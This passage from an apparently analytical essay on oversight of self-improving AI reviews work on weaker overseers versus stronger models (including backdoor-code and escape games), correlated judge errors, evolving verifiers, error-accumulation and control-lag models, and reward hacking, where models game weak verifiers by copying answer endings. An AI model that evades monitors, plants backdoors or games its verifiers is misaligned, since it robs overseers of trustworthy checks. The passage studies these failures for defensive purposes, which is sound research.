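These are old models, but a more recent experiment separates solving from checking more cleanly. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, until it stopped improving. On test problems that the original model had solved less than a fifth of the time, the trained model succeeded on 37% of first attempts. But its comments on its own solutions helped it only slightly more than the original model's comments did. In this one model and subject,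 training greatly improved the ability to solve problems but barely improved the ability to check solutions.

A model's measured skill at checking also depends on how it is asked to check. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among 16 of their own solutions. When a model scored the solutions one at a time, it often gave most of them full marks. In one coding problem, 12 of the 16 got 10 out of 10. Comparing solutions in pairs worked better, raising the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's choices from 66% to 73% on one set of programming contests.

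The software around the model matters even more when the model has to write the verifier. In *Veritas*, which builds verifiers before any attempt at the task exists, one model wrote verifiers inside eight agent frameworks. On customer-service tasks, the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A weak check may therefore come from a poor method, which is easier to fix than a model that cannot judge.

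### When the overseer is weaker

An outside corrector is often a less capable model than the system it checks, because people have more reason to trust it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each kind of oversight as a game. One player, the Guard, oversees, and the other, which they call Houdini, tries to get past it. Models play both roles against one another. The win rates give each model two Elo ratings, as in chess: E_G for its skill as a Guard and E_H for its skill as a Houdini. The chance that a Guard wins is

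P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then relate both ratings to general capability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that a model needs some minimum capability to play at all. Above that minimum, the rating in each role rises linearly with general capability, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A simple game of counting to 21 fitted this pattern.

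On the rising part, write m_G and m_H for the slopes of the two lines and a_G and a_H for their starting heights. If the Guard has general capability g and Houdini has g + Δ, the Guard's lead is

E_G − E_H = (a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H)g − m_HΔ

The first term is the advantage the game gives the Guard, and the last is the disadvantage of overseeing a more capable player. If both players improve and the distance Δ between them stays the same, only the middle term changes. For example, a Guard that leads by 100 points wins 64% of games. If both players then gain 400 points of general capability, with a slope of 0.5 for the Guard and 1 for Houdini, the lead becomes a deficit of 100 points and the Guard wins 36%. With the slopes swapped, it wins 85%. An overseer can therefore become less effective even if it never falls further behind in general capability.

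| Game | What the Guard has to do | How ratings rise with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The Guard's rises, Houdini's is flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Houdini's rises, the Guard's is nearly flat | 10.0% |
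| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a simulation | The Guard's rises, Houdini's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games the slopes favour the overseer (the Guard), but the success rates are still poor. The slopes determine only the direction of change, and how far ahead or behind the Guard begins depends on the starting heights. The 51.7% success rate for Debate is only 1.7 points above what a judge would get by flipping a coin.

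Each success rate is the probability that every step in a chain of oversight succeeds. A trusted Guard checks a somewhat stronger model, which becomes the next Guard if it passes, until the chain reaches the target. Suppose both slopes are 1, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal capability, and the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. With one step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, it wins each step 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. With eight steps, each is easier to win, but the chance of winning all eight falls to 27%. Engels and colleagues report success with the best number of steps, so their low figures already include the benefit of proceeding gradually.

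A system whose current version approves the next is such a chain by definition. But I would not take the percentages as forecasts for it, because the models were following instructions to play an adversary, the calculation assumes that no rating levels off, and Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like. The steep line for Backdoor Code might also flatten once every model can write the code, since stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked at all, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice.

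The calculation also multiplies the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. If each version inherits the blind spots of the one before, a fault that one Guard misses is likely to get past the next.

### Do capable models make the same mistakes?

A second model is useful as a checker only if it is right in cases where the first is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

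κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the probability that the two models choose the same option when each draws an answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always agree.

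If two fully confident models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions, and they will share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%. Their expected agreement, c_exp, is therefore 0.653. If they actually agree on 84% of questions, κ is about 0.54.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both broad benchmarks they used, more accurate models made more similar errors.

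Correlated errors can make checking worse even when the models make fewer errors overall. On yes-or-no questions, for example, two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors (κ = 0) are both wrong 9% of the time, so the second misses 30% of the first one's mistakes. Two models with 90% accuracy and a κ of 0.6 are both wrong only 6.4% of the time, but the second misses 64% of the first one's mistakes. These κ values are only illustrative. Anyone who counts only final errors will not notice that checking has become worse until the system is given a task where the remaining errors do serious harm.

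Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that they gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the right answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The effect also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough to avoid it.

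By the same logic, a weaker model can be a good teacher if it differs enough from its student. In 12 pairings over 15 tasks, larger models trained on labels from smaller models that had specialised in the task. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their teachers averaged 79.2%. Students gained more where they and their teachers made different errors, though much of that relationship disappeared after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between them.

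Some of the measured similarity may not come from shared blind spots. Some wrong options are plausible enough that any model might choose them. If a question's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation but doesn't rule out wrong answer keys. Their measurements also cover only multiple-choice questions. Still, a system that checks a successor built from its own weights and data probably shares more blind spots with it than two models from rival companies share with each other.

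### Training the verifier along with the generator

If the ability to check work doesn't reliably come with the ability to do it, developers can train or select for checking. Two of the projects that do so, V1 and self-trained verification, change models' weights. The other two change only the software and instructions around a model. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, and *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* describes the other.

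| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What ties the verifier to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | The weights of one model that both writes and judges programs | The problems and the reward rules | The results of running the programs on test cases |
| Self-trained verification | The verifier's weights, then the generator's | The verifier, while the generator trains | Reference solutions and known answers |
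| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The code of the agents, their evaluators and the agent that edits both | The language model and the scoring software | Human decisions or test results on held-out examples |
| Verifier-harness co-evolution | A verifier program and the agent's stored procedures | All model weights | Pairs of responses in which one is a deliberately damaged copy |

In V1, a model writes several programs for a problem and then compares them in pairs, giving each a score v between 0 and 1. Test cases determine the true score y, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if not. The model's reward for scoring a program is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. Without the cut-off, the model could get half the maximum reward by scoring every program 0.5 without judging any of them.

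Singh and colleagues also had to guard against training drifting towards empty programs. This can happen because the same weights write and verify programs, and the verifier gets the full reward for scoring both programs in a pair at 0 if both are wrong. No wrong program is easier to recognise than an empty one. Suppose the two rewards count equally, and the model earns an average of 0.4 for writing honest programs and 0.5 for judging them, for a total of 0.9. If it writes empty programs instead, it earns 0 for writing and 1 for judging them perfectly, so its total rises to 1.0 even though the system is now useless.

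The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the generator writes nothing correct, there is then no reward for judging either. The other program in a pair can still be empty, but the generator earns no reward for writing it. The collapse also shows a problem with measuring a verifier by its accuracy, which can rise simply because the programs have become easier to judge.

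With these safeguards, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat one trained only to write programs by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and no checking at test time. Learning to judge programs seems to have made it better at writing them. Singh and colleagues also trained the verifier on programs that the original model had written beforehand, which did worse on all three benchmarks. This is fairly direct evidence that a verifier benefits from training on the generator's current mistakes, though it comes from one small model and a short training run.

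Self-trained verification relies on the observation that a model may miss the flaw in a solution but find it when it has a correct solution to compare with. Wu and Raghunathan use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the reference solution, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's verdicts and comments without it. In a test where the verifier comments and the generator revises for up to 20 rounds, Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, solved 17.8% without a verifier. On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier raised the success rate from 1.5% to 21.0%.

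A trained verifier half the generator's size did almost as well in mathematics, at 26.4%. In Engels and colleagues' terms, training can raise the Guard's rating without raising its general capability, so a corrector need not be as large as the system it corrects. But this training requires problems that somebody has already solved, and it is an open question how far a verifier trained this way can judge work beyond anything in its references.

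Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and trained the generator with its comments. Averaged over two sets of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, and success after 20 rounds of revision rose from 30.4% to 43.3%. When the generator commented on its own work during training, it reached 29.8% and 39.4%, so most of the gain did not require the specially trained verifier. Both versions based the reward on known answers, so poor comments could waste an attempt but could not make a wrong answer count as right.

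The Red Queen Gödel Machine works in epochs. During each epoch, a single frozen evaluator judges all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on an anchor, a held-out set of examples with known verdicts, such as research papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores better on the anchor, using a cautious estimate that discounts lucky results. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because those scores reflect a different standard from the new ones.

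Iacob and colleagues show how much damage a bad replacement can do. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor. If every measured accuracy is within η of the true one, and the system picks the evaluator with the highest measurement, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With η at 0.03, a replacement can lose at most 6 points. The guarantee covers accuracy on the anchor and nothing else.

The results are strongest where tests could already measure the agents' performance. In software engineering, an evolved code reviewer provided a second signal alongside the tests, and the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation.

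There was no such test for writing papers. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from the fixed search. The evolving system produced one of the four reviewers, but without it the figures are 43.7% and 25.7%, so it doesn't explain the difference. A bigger worry is that individual reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of the same writer's papers, and that no human reviewer saw any of them. The evolved writer is better at getting papers accepted by automated reviewers, but it is unknown whether the papers themselves are better.

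The gain in mathematical proofs is doubtful even on the project's own measures. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a fixed, hand-built prover averaged 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.4. The hand-built prover earned full marks more often.

The reviewer from the fixed search seemed biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. The evolving system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Its final reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Equal rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The correction also led the final reviewer to reject about 19 of every 50 human papers that people had accepted. This follows from its 80% accuracy and 32% acceptance rate on the human papers,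 half of which human reviewers had accepted.

Verifier-harness co-evolution needs no human verdicts to anchor its verifier. It damages one property of a response, for instance by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim, and the verifier should rank the original above the damaged copy. A new verifier has to improve on the kind of damage that the current one is worst at detecting, so gains on easier kinds can't make up for that weakness. It must also win more held-out comparisons than it loses against the current verifier, without getting much worse on any kind of damage.

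With an 8-billion-parameter model, a model judge preferred the resulting responses to unrevised ones 59% of the time, where 50% is parity. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, the full system reached 58.3%, and a version with a fixed verifier reached 56.6%. Updating the verifier therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gain over parity, and most of the rest came from using a verifier to guide revisions. The judge, the verifier's model and the agent's model all belong to the Qwen family, so the affinity that Goel and colleagues found may have raised these scores. On three benchmarks with objective scoring, the average rose from 36.1% to 38.5%.

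### Should the verifier change too?

One argument for an evolving verifier is that the fixed verifiers people use have errors, which will persist if the verifiers can never change. *Veritas* gives the example of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software tasks. Developers who screened 1,699 of the tasks flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A later audit of the 500 tasks in the cleaned version found 26 whose tests still accepted wrong patches.

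But a new verifier is not necessarily better than the one it replaces. The verifiers that *Veritas* generates err mainly by rejecting correct work, which wastes improvements but does not let faults build up. An evolving verifier could instead err by accepting faulty work. If it learns from the agent's accepted work, each wrong acceptance can make the next one more likely, and the verifier-harness paper warns that an evolving verifier can reinforce its own errors. With a fixed verifier, people can at least compare this month's system with last year's on the same scale.

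The measured advantage of a changing verifier over a frozen one is modest so far, at 1.7 points in the cleanest comparison. Wu and Raghunathan got large gains with a frozen verifier, but they trained the generator for only one round, which gave the verifier little time to become outdated.

None of the four systems lets the verifier judge its own replacement. Each keeps some fixed evidence that the verifier cannot rewrite: test cases, reference solutions, human decisions or damaged copies. This evidence can be used to judge the work directly or to judge the verifier. Judging the verifier is useful when there are many old verdicts but no direct test of new work, as with research papers. The evidence should then be protected as it would be in a sealed audit, because competing verifiers that are scored on it many times may end up fitting its quirks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine provides some of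 this protection, since the agent that edits the code sees results only from separate training examples.

An anchor can only select for the skills it tests. If the anchor for the record-copying agent's verifier consists of correct and garbled dates, a new verifier could outscore every rival and still approve records taken from the locked files, because no example tests whether the agent should have opened them. The same problem can arise gradually, as the system's work moves away from the examples. A reviewer selected using human verdicts on human papers may be good at judging the first AI-written papers but mediocre at judging papers that depend on methods no human author used.

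Keeping the verifier current also takes computation, because each replacement makes the old scores meaningless and old work has to be scored again. Iacob and colleagues limit this by spacing the replacements further and further apart. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, scoring old work again takes at most twice the evaluation budget in total. But the agents keep changing between replacements, and late in a long search the gaps are so long that the verifier is close to fixed most of the time.

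## How strong and how frequent correction must be

Leaving a verifier unchanged for a long time does little harm if few faults get past it and those few do not spread. How strong and frequent correction must be therefore depends on how quickly faults accumulate. The model below makes this dependence exact, though it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

### A model of accumulating error

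Let uₜ be the amount of uncorrected error in a system after round t. In the next round, old errors multiply by λ because new work builds on them. If the record-copying agent reuses a routine that garbles dates in a new report, one fault becomes two. The round also adds b new errors. The corrector then removes a share p of the total, which leaves

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − p)(λuₜ + b)

Each round thus multiplies the existing error by (1 − p)λ and adds a fixed amount. If (1 − p)λ is below 1, the contribution of each old error fades and the total settles. If it is 1 or more, the total grows forever. Error therefore stays bounded only if

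p > 1 − 1/λ

and it then settles at (1 − p)b / (1 − (1 − p)λ).

With λ = 1.2, the corrector must remove more than a sixth of all errors each round to keep the total bounded. If the rate of new errors, b, is 1, the total settles at 4.375 when p = 0.3 and grows without limit when p = 0.1. Changing b does not affect the threshold. At p = 0.3, doubling b to 2 doubles the settled level to 8.75.

A corrector can also start strong and weaken as the work gets harder to check. If p starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a factor of 1.1 each round, it falls below the threshold in round 12. If the total error starts at zero, it rises by 0.78 in round 11 and by 0.89 in round 12, so someone watching only the total would have no reason to think that anything had changed.

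Frequency matters in a similar way. If correction comes only every n rounds, errors multiply by λⁿ in between, and the total stays bounded only if (1 − p)λⁿ is below 1. These are the results for p = 0.5:

| Rounds between corrections | Factor from one correction to the next | Error remaining after each correction, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 13.4 |
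| 4 | 1.04 | Grows without limit |

Suppose an agent releases fifty versions a week and an auditor checks it once a week. Each audit would have to remove about 99.99% of the errors if λ were 1.2, but 40% would be enough if λ were 1.01. A developer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how fast errors spread to judge whether a weekly audit is adequate.

Delayed correction is less dangerous than infrequent correction, provided that each repair removes everything built on the mistake. Suppose an auditor checks every round and flags half of the errors, but each repair arrives four rounds later. If the repair removes the flagged errors and all their copies, the number of errors settles at about 8, whereas it would grow without limit if the audits came only every four rounds. If the repair removes only the original errors and leaves the copies, the number can grow without limit even with an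 audit every round. This is a reason to return to the version before the mistake instead of patching the current one, although a rollback also discards any good changes made since.

The result depends most on the assumption that λ is greater than 1. If people replace old code faster than its faults spread, λ is below 1 and the error stays bounded even without a corrector. At λ = 0.9 and b = 1, the error settles at 10.

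The model also assumes that the corrector removes a fixed share of the errors. A human reviewer may instead have time to fix only two errors per round. With λ = 1.2 and b = 1, that reviewer can clear any backlog below 5 but never one above 5. A single bad release could therefore make a previously adequate reviewer inadequate, even if the reviewer works as hard as before.

Finally, the model treats all errors alike. Suppose half the errors are garbled dates and half are records taken from locked files, and the corrector removes 60% of the first kind and none of the second. It removes 30% of errors overall, which is above the threshold, but the errors involving locked files still grow by 20% a round. An error in the system's aims can therefore keep growing even when the overall correction rate is above the threshold.

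Keeping error bounded is a weaker requirement than improving in every cycle. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for safeguarding self-improvement, gives the example of a system with a 60% chance of improving in each cycle. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, the system has about a 0.6% chance of improving in ten cycles in a row, but about a 79% chance of being better after ten cycles than at the start. A corrector can therefore let some bad cycles through, as long as their effects do not compound. *SAHOO* recommends a warning, and possibly a pause, when the estimated risk of getting worse passes a threshold. Developers might set this threshold from the risks they observed during a validation period, but it will be too lax if that period was already risky.

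### Models of unverified capability

Published models of self-improvement mostly concern capability, but some contain a similar threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), gains in capability speed up later research after a delay, while the remaining problems get harder. A small extra gain amplifies itself only if this speedup outweighs the growing difficulty. More computing power or more researchers can speed up progress without moving the system across this threshold, just as a larger b raises the level of error but doesn't make it grow without bound. Rapid growth is therefore not enough to show that improvement has begun to amplify itself, and improvement can begin to amplify itself without rapid growth.

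Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability could grow to infinity in a finite time. If I is capability and its growth rate is at least aIᵏ, with k above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than time I(0)¹⁻ᵏ / (a(k − 1)). With I(0) = 1, a = 0.1 per year and k = 2, that is ten years. If growth is at most proportional to capability, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. Physical limits on power and bandwidth would intervene in practice, but correction would be difficult even early on, because the rounds of self-modification would presumably get shorter and an auditor with a fixed response time would miss more of them between verdicts.

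Jafari and colleagues propose an evaluation gate as one of their controls. If the gate holds back each version until its evaluation is complete, as a pause in training can also do, each round produces one evaluation result, however fast the system could otherwise change. But capability then grows only as fast as the evaluations allow, which gives developers in a hurry a reason to remove the gate.

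Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "control lag" for cases where consequential changes to a system come faster than people can assess and respond to them. They caution that lag does not prove safeguards will fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, or people can delay its release.

Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that capability can grow faster than control while the safeguards still have a margin to spare, and that an inadequate safeguard can improve faster than capability and remain inadequate. In the error model with λ = 1.2, a corrector whose p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 still keeps error bounded, while one whose p rises from 0.05 to 0.15 still fails to. They add that capability and control have no agreed common scale, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Showing that correction has fallen behind requires identifying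 which errors get through and what they do, which a comparison of growth rates cannot do.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do use a gap, which they define in terms of costs. Agents can do some share of all tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to verify some share. The measurability gap, Δm, is the first share minus the second. If agents can profitably do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 40%, the gap is 0.3. Let τ be alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and T the human time that goes into steering and checking. When the gap is positive, alignment changes at the rate

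dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

where η is the drift per unit of gap. For constant values, alignment settles at T / (T + ηΔm). With a gap of 0.3 and η set to 1 for illustration, it settles at 0.25 if T is 0.1 and at 0.63 if T is 0.5. With no oversight at all, it decays exponentially towards zero.

This model has no runaway threshold because misaligned work does not produce more misaligned work, whereas in the error model it does when λ is above 1. Any positive amount of oversight keeps alignment above zero, and slightly less oversight makes the result slightly worse. I find the error model more plausible for self-modifying systems, at least where agents build on shared code or a shared library of skills. Gradual decline may be the better description of a company where agents do separate jobs and don't learn from one another.

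In both models, constant oversight may not be enough. Holding alignment at 0.9 requires T to be nine times ηΔm, so if the gap doubles, oversight must double too. Catalini and colleagues argue that oversight might instead weaken, because people learn to check work partly by doing it. In their model, people's experience settles at a level proportional to the time they spend on routine work and simulated practice. If agents take on half of the routine work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking each task doubles. This is one way the corrector's share p could fall round after round. Another is the problem Engels and colleagues studied, in which overseers improve more slowly than the systems they oversee.

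The gap is a rough measure of what goes unchecked. Suppose agents can profitably do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify half, but only 20% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, so the equation predicts no drift, yet agents do 30% of all tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this unverified share creates the risk. They use the gap as a stand-in for it because the two become equal once agents can do nearly all tasks.

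Their warning about using AI to verify AI depends on a similar simplification. Automated checks narrow the measured gap, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so they multiply η by a penalty that they assume is much larger than 1. Drift is the product of this larger η and the narrower gap. If automated checks narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.05 and the penalty is 5, drift falls by half. The warning holds only if the penalty is larger than the factor by which the gap narrows. The correlated errors that Goel and colleagues measured make some penalty likely, but a checker that shares many blind spots can still catch other mistakes. It would do net harm mainly if people relied on it and gave up better checks.

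Without making the corrector stronger, a developer can also limit the damage from what it misses by reducing the amount of work that agents do. Catalini and colleagues multiply the unaligned share by the unverified share to estimate how much of the agents' work is misdirected without anyone noticing. If alignment is 0.8 and people verify 60% of the work, the result is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. If they verify only 20%, it is 16%, so a developer who wants to keep the total harm constant has to halve the amount of work.

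### A fixed verifier under growing optimisation

Researchers can measure how long a fixed verifier remains useful with reward models. These models learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but with enough optimisation their quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

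Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for large numbers of human judgements. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, so its score (the "gold" score) counted as true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

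They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to produce answers with higher scores. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the distribution of answers from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and used its square root, d, as the distance. The gold score followed a simple curve for each method, with coefficients α for the initial gain and β for the later loss. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

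| Method | Gold score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Score at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The distances are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

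Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In this setting, the penalty could keep the model from going past the peak, but it did not raise the peak.

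Developers can also train a new reward model on fresh judgements as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect by dividing the distance d into k equal stages, each with its own reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

d(α − β log(d/k))

For a fixed d, multiplying the number of stages by ten always adds the same amount to the score, so the benefit of each further retraining shrinks. But if developers retrain whenever the model has moved a set distance s, then d/k always equals s, and the score is d(α − β log s), which has no peak. More optimisation then keeps helping as long as s is less than e^(α/β). In this formula, the amount of change between corrections matters, not the time between them.

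Under these assumptions the score rises forever, so they must fail somewhere. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down for very short stages, and they did not test whether α and β stay constant. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each iteration gains less than the last. The gains could be shrinking only because of the logarithm in the formula, or because fresh feedback becomes less informative as the answers improve.

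Later work suggests that overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Length is one feature that models can exploit, because such training is known to favour long answers. Correcting for it during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

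How much feedback a given amount of optimisation requires is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

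The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. A method can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of 2M normal draws is about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the average.

A useful K is therefore roughly the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Each extra unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 40%. If a fixed set of judgements is the only source of feedback, its size must grow exponentially to keep up with a linear increase in optimisation.

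Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gain they could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, though the exact form is less certain. For the smallest model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting.

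The bound levels off and never falls, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues peak and then decline. A reward model that made the best possible use of its data would eventually stop helping but would do no harm, so the decline probably comes from reward models that give confident scores to answers unlike any they have seen. The bound covers only comparisons that people choose in advance. Fresh judgements of the model's current answers may do better, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case open.

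It is less clear whether a more capable model exploits a fixed verifier more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, and the gap between it and the reward model's score was similar. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold for models that can. Four years later, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still relies on this comparison for the effect of model size. It also lists a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, and another that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. The evidence is too thin to say which way the effect goes for current systems.

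### How much auditing a faulty verifier needs

Much recent training uses automatic checks instead of reward models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code on tests. This program, called a verifier, may accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse what happens when training continues against such a verifier.

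Let A be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of those accepted answers that are wrong, which the paper calls hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is then A(1 − h). If A rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 20% to 50%, the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 40%. This share falls whenever the rise in h lowers it by more than the rise in A raises it. The reward depends only on A, so it rises even when the share of correct answers falls.

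The theory also specifies when h grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The share of hacks grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The product on the left, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also pushes the model from correct answers towards hacks. For instance, if a model learns to get the end of an answer right, copying the ending may be easier for the model than working out the whole answer. The other term, hack bias, is never negative and increases with h, because training reinforces hacks in proportion to how often they already occur.

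Hacks can therefore multiply like the old errors in the model above. If leakage is negative, hacks decline when h is below a threshold and grow when it is above, though the threshold shifts as training changes the model. In simulations with a simple choice problem, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. The same verifier can thus be good enough for a model that rarely cheats but harmful for one that already cheats often.

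Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem. The verifier rewards hacks and correct answers alike, so the record looks the same either way. This is the zero-distance case of Guo and colleagues' bound. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on the record can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. The proof allows for any pattern of correct and incorrect answers consistent with the verifier. A monitor that understands the task could rule out many of these patterns by reading the answers, but only by using knowledge that the verifier's feedback doesn't contain.

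The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to find out which are correct, then add a correction to each training step that makes the audited hacks less likely. On its own, this correction could also make correct answers less likely, because hacks and correct answers depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any reduction in hacks means an equal increase in correct answers.

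If c is the strength of the correction and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks, then after training for time t

h(t) ≤ e^(−ct)h(0) + (D/4c)(1 − e^(−ct))

The effect of the initial hacks fades, and in the long run the share of hacks h is at most D/(4c), where D is the pressure and c is the strength of the correction. To guarantee a share no higher than 5%, the correction has to be five times as strong as the pressure. If the pressure doubles as the system becomes more capable, the correction has to double too. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the model produces and the correction keeps its strength throughout training.

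The researchers tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that started wrong but ended with the correct two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

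After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. When the auditor checked each accepted answer with probability one in four, 95.2% were correct.

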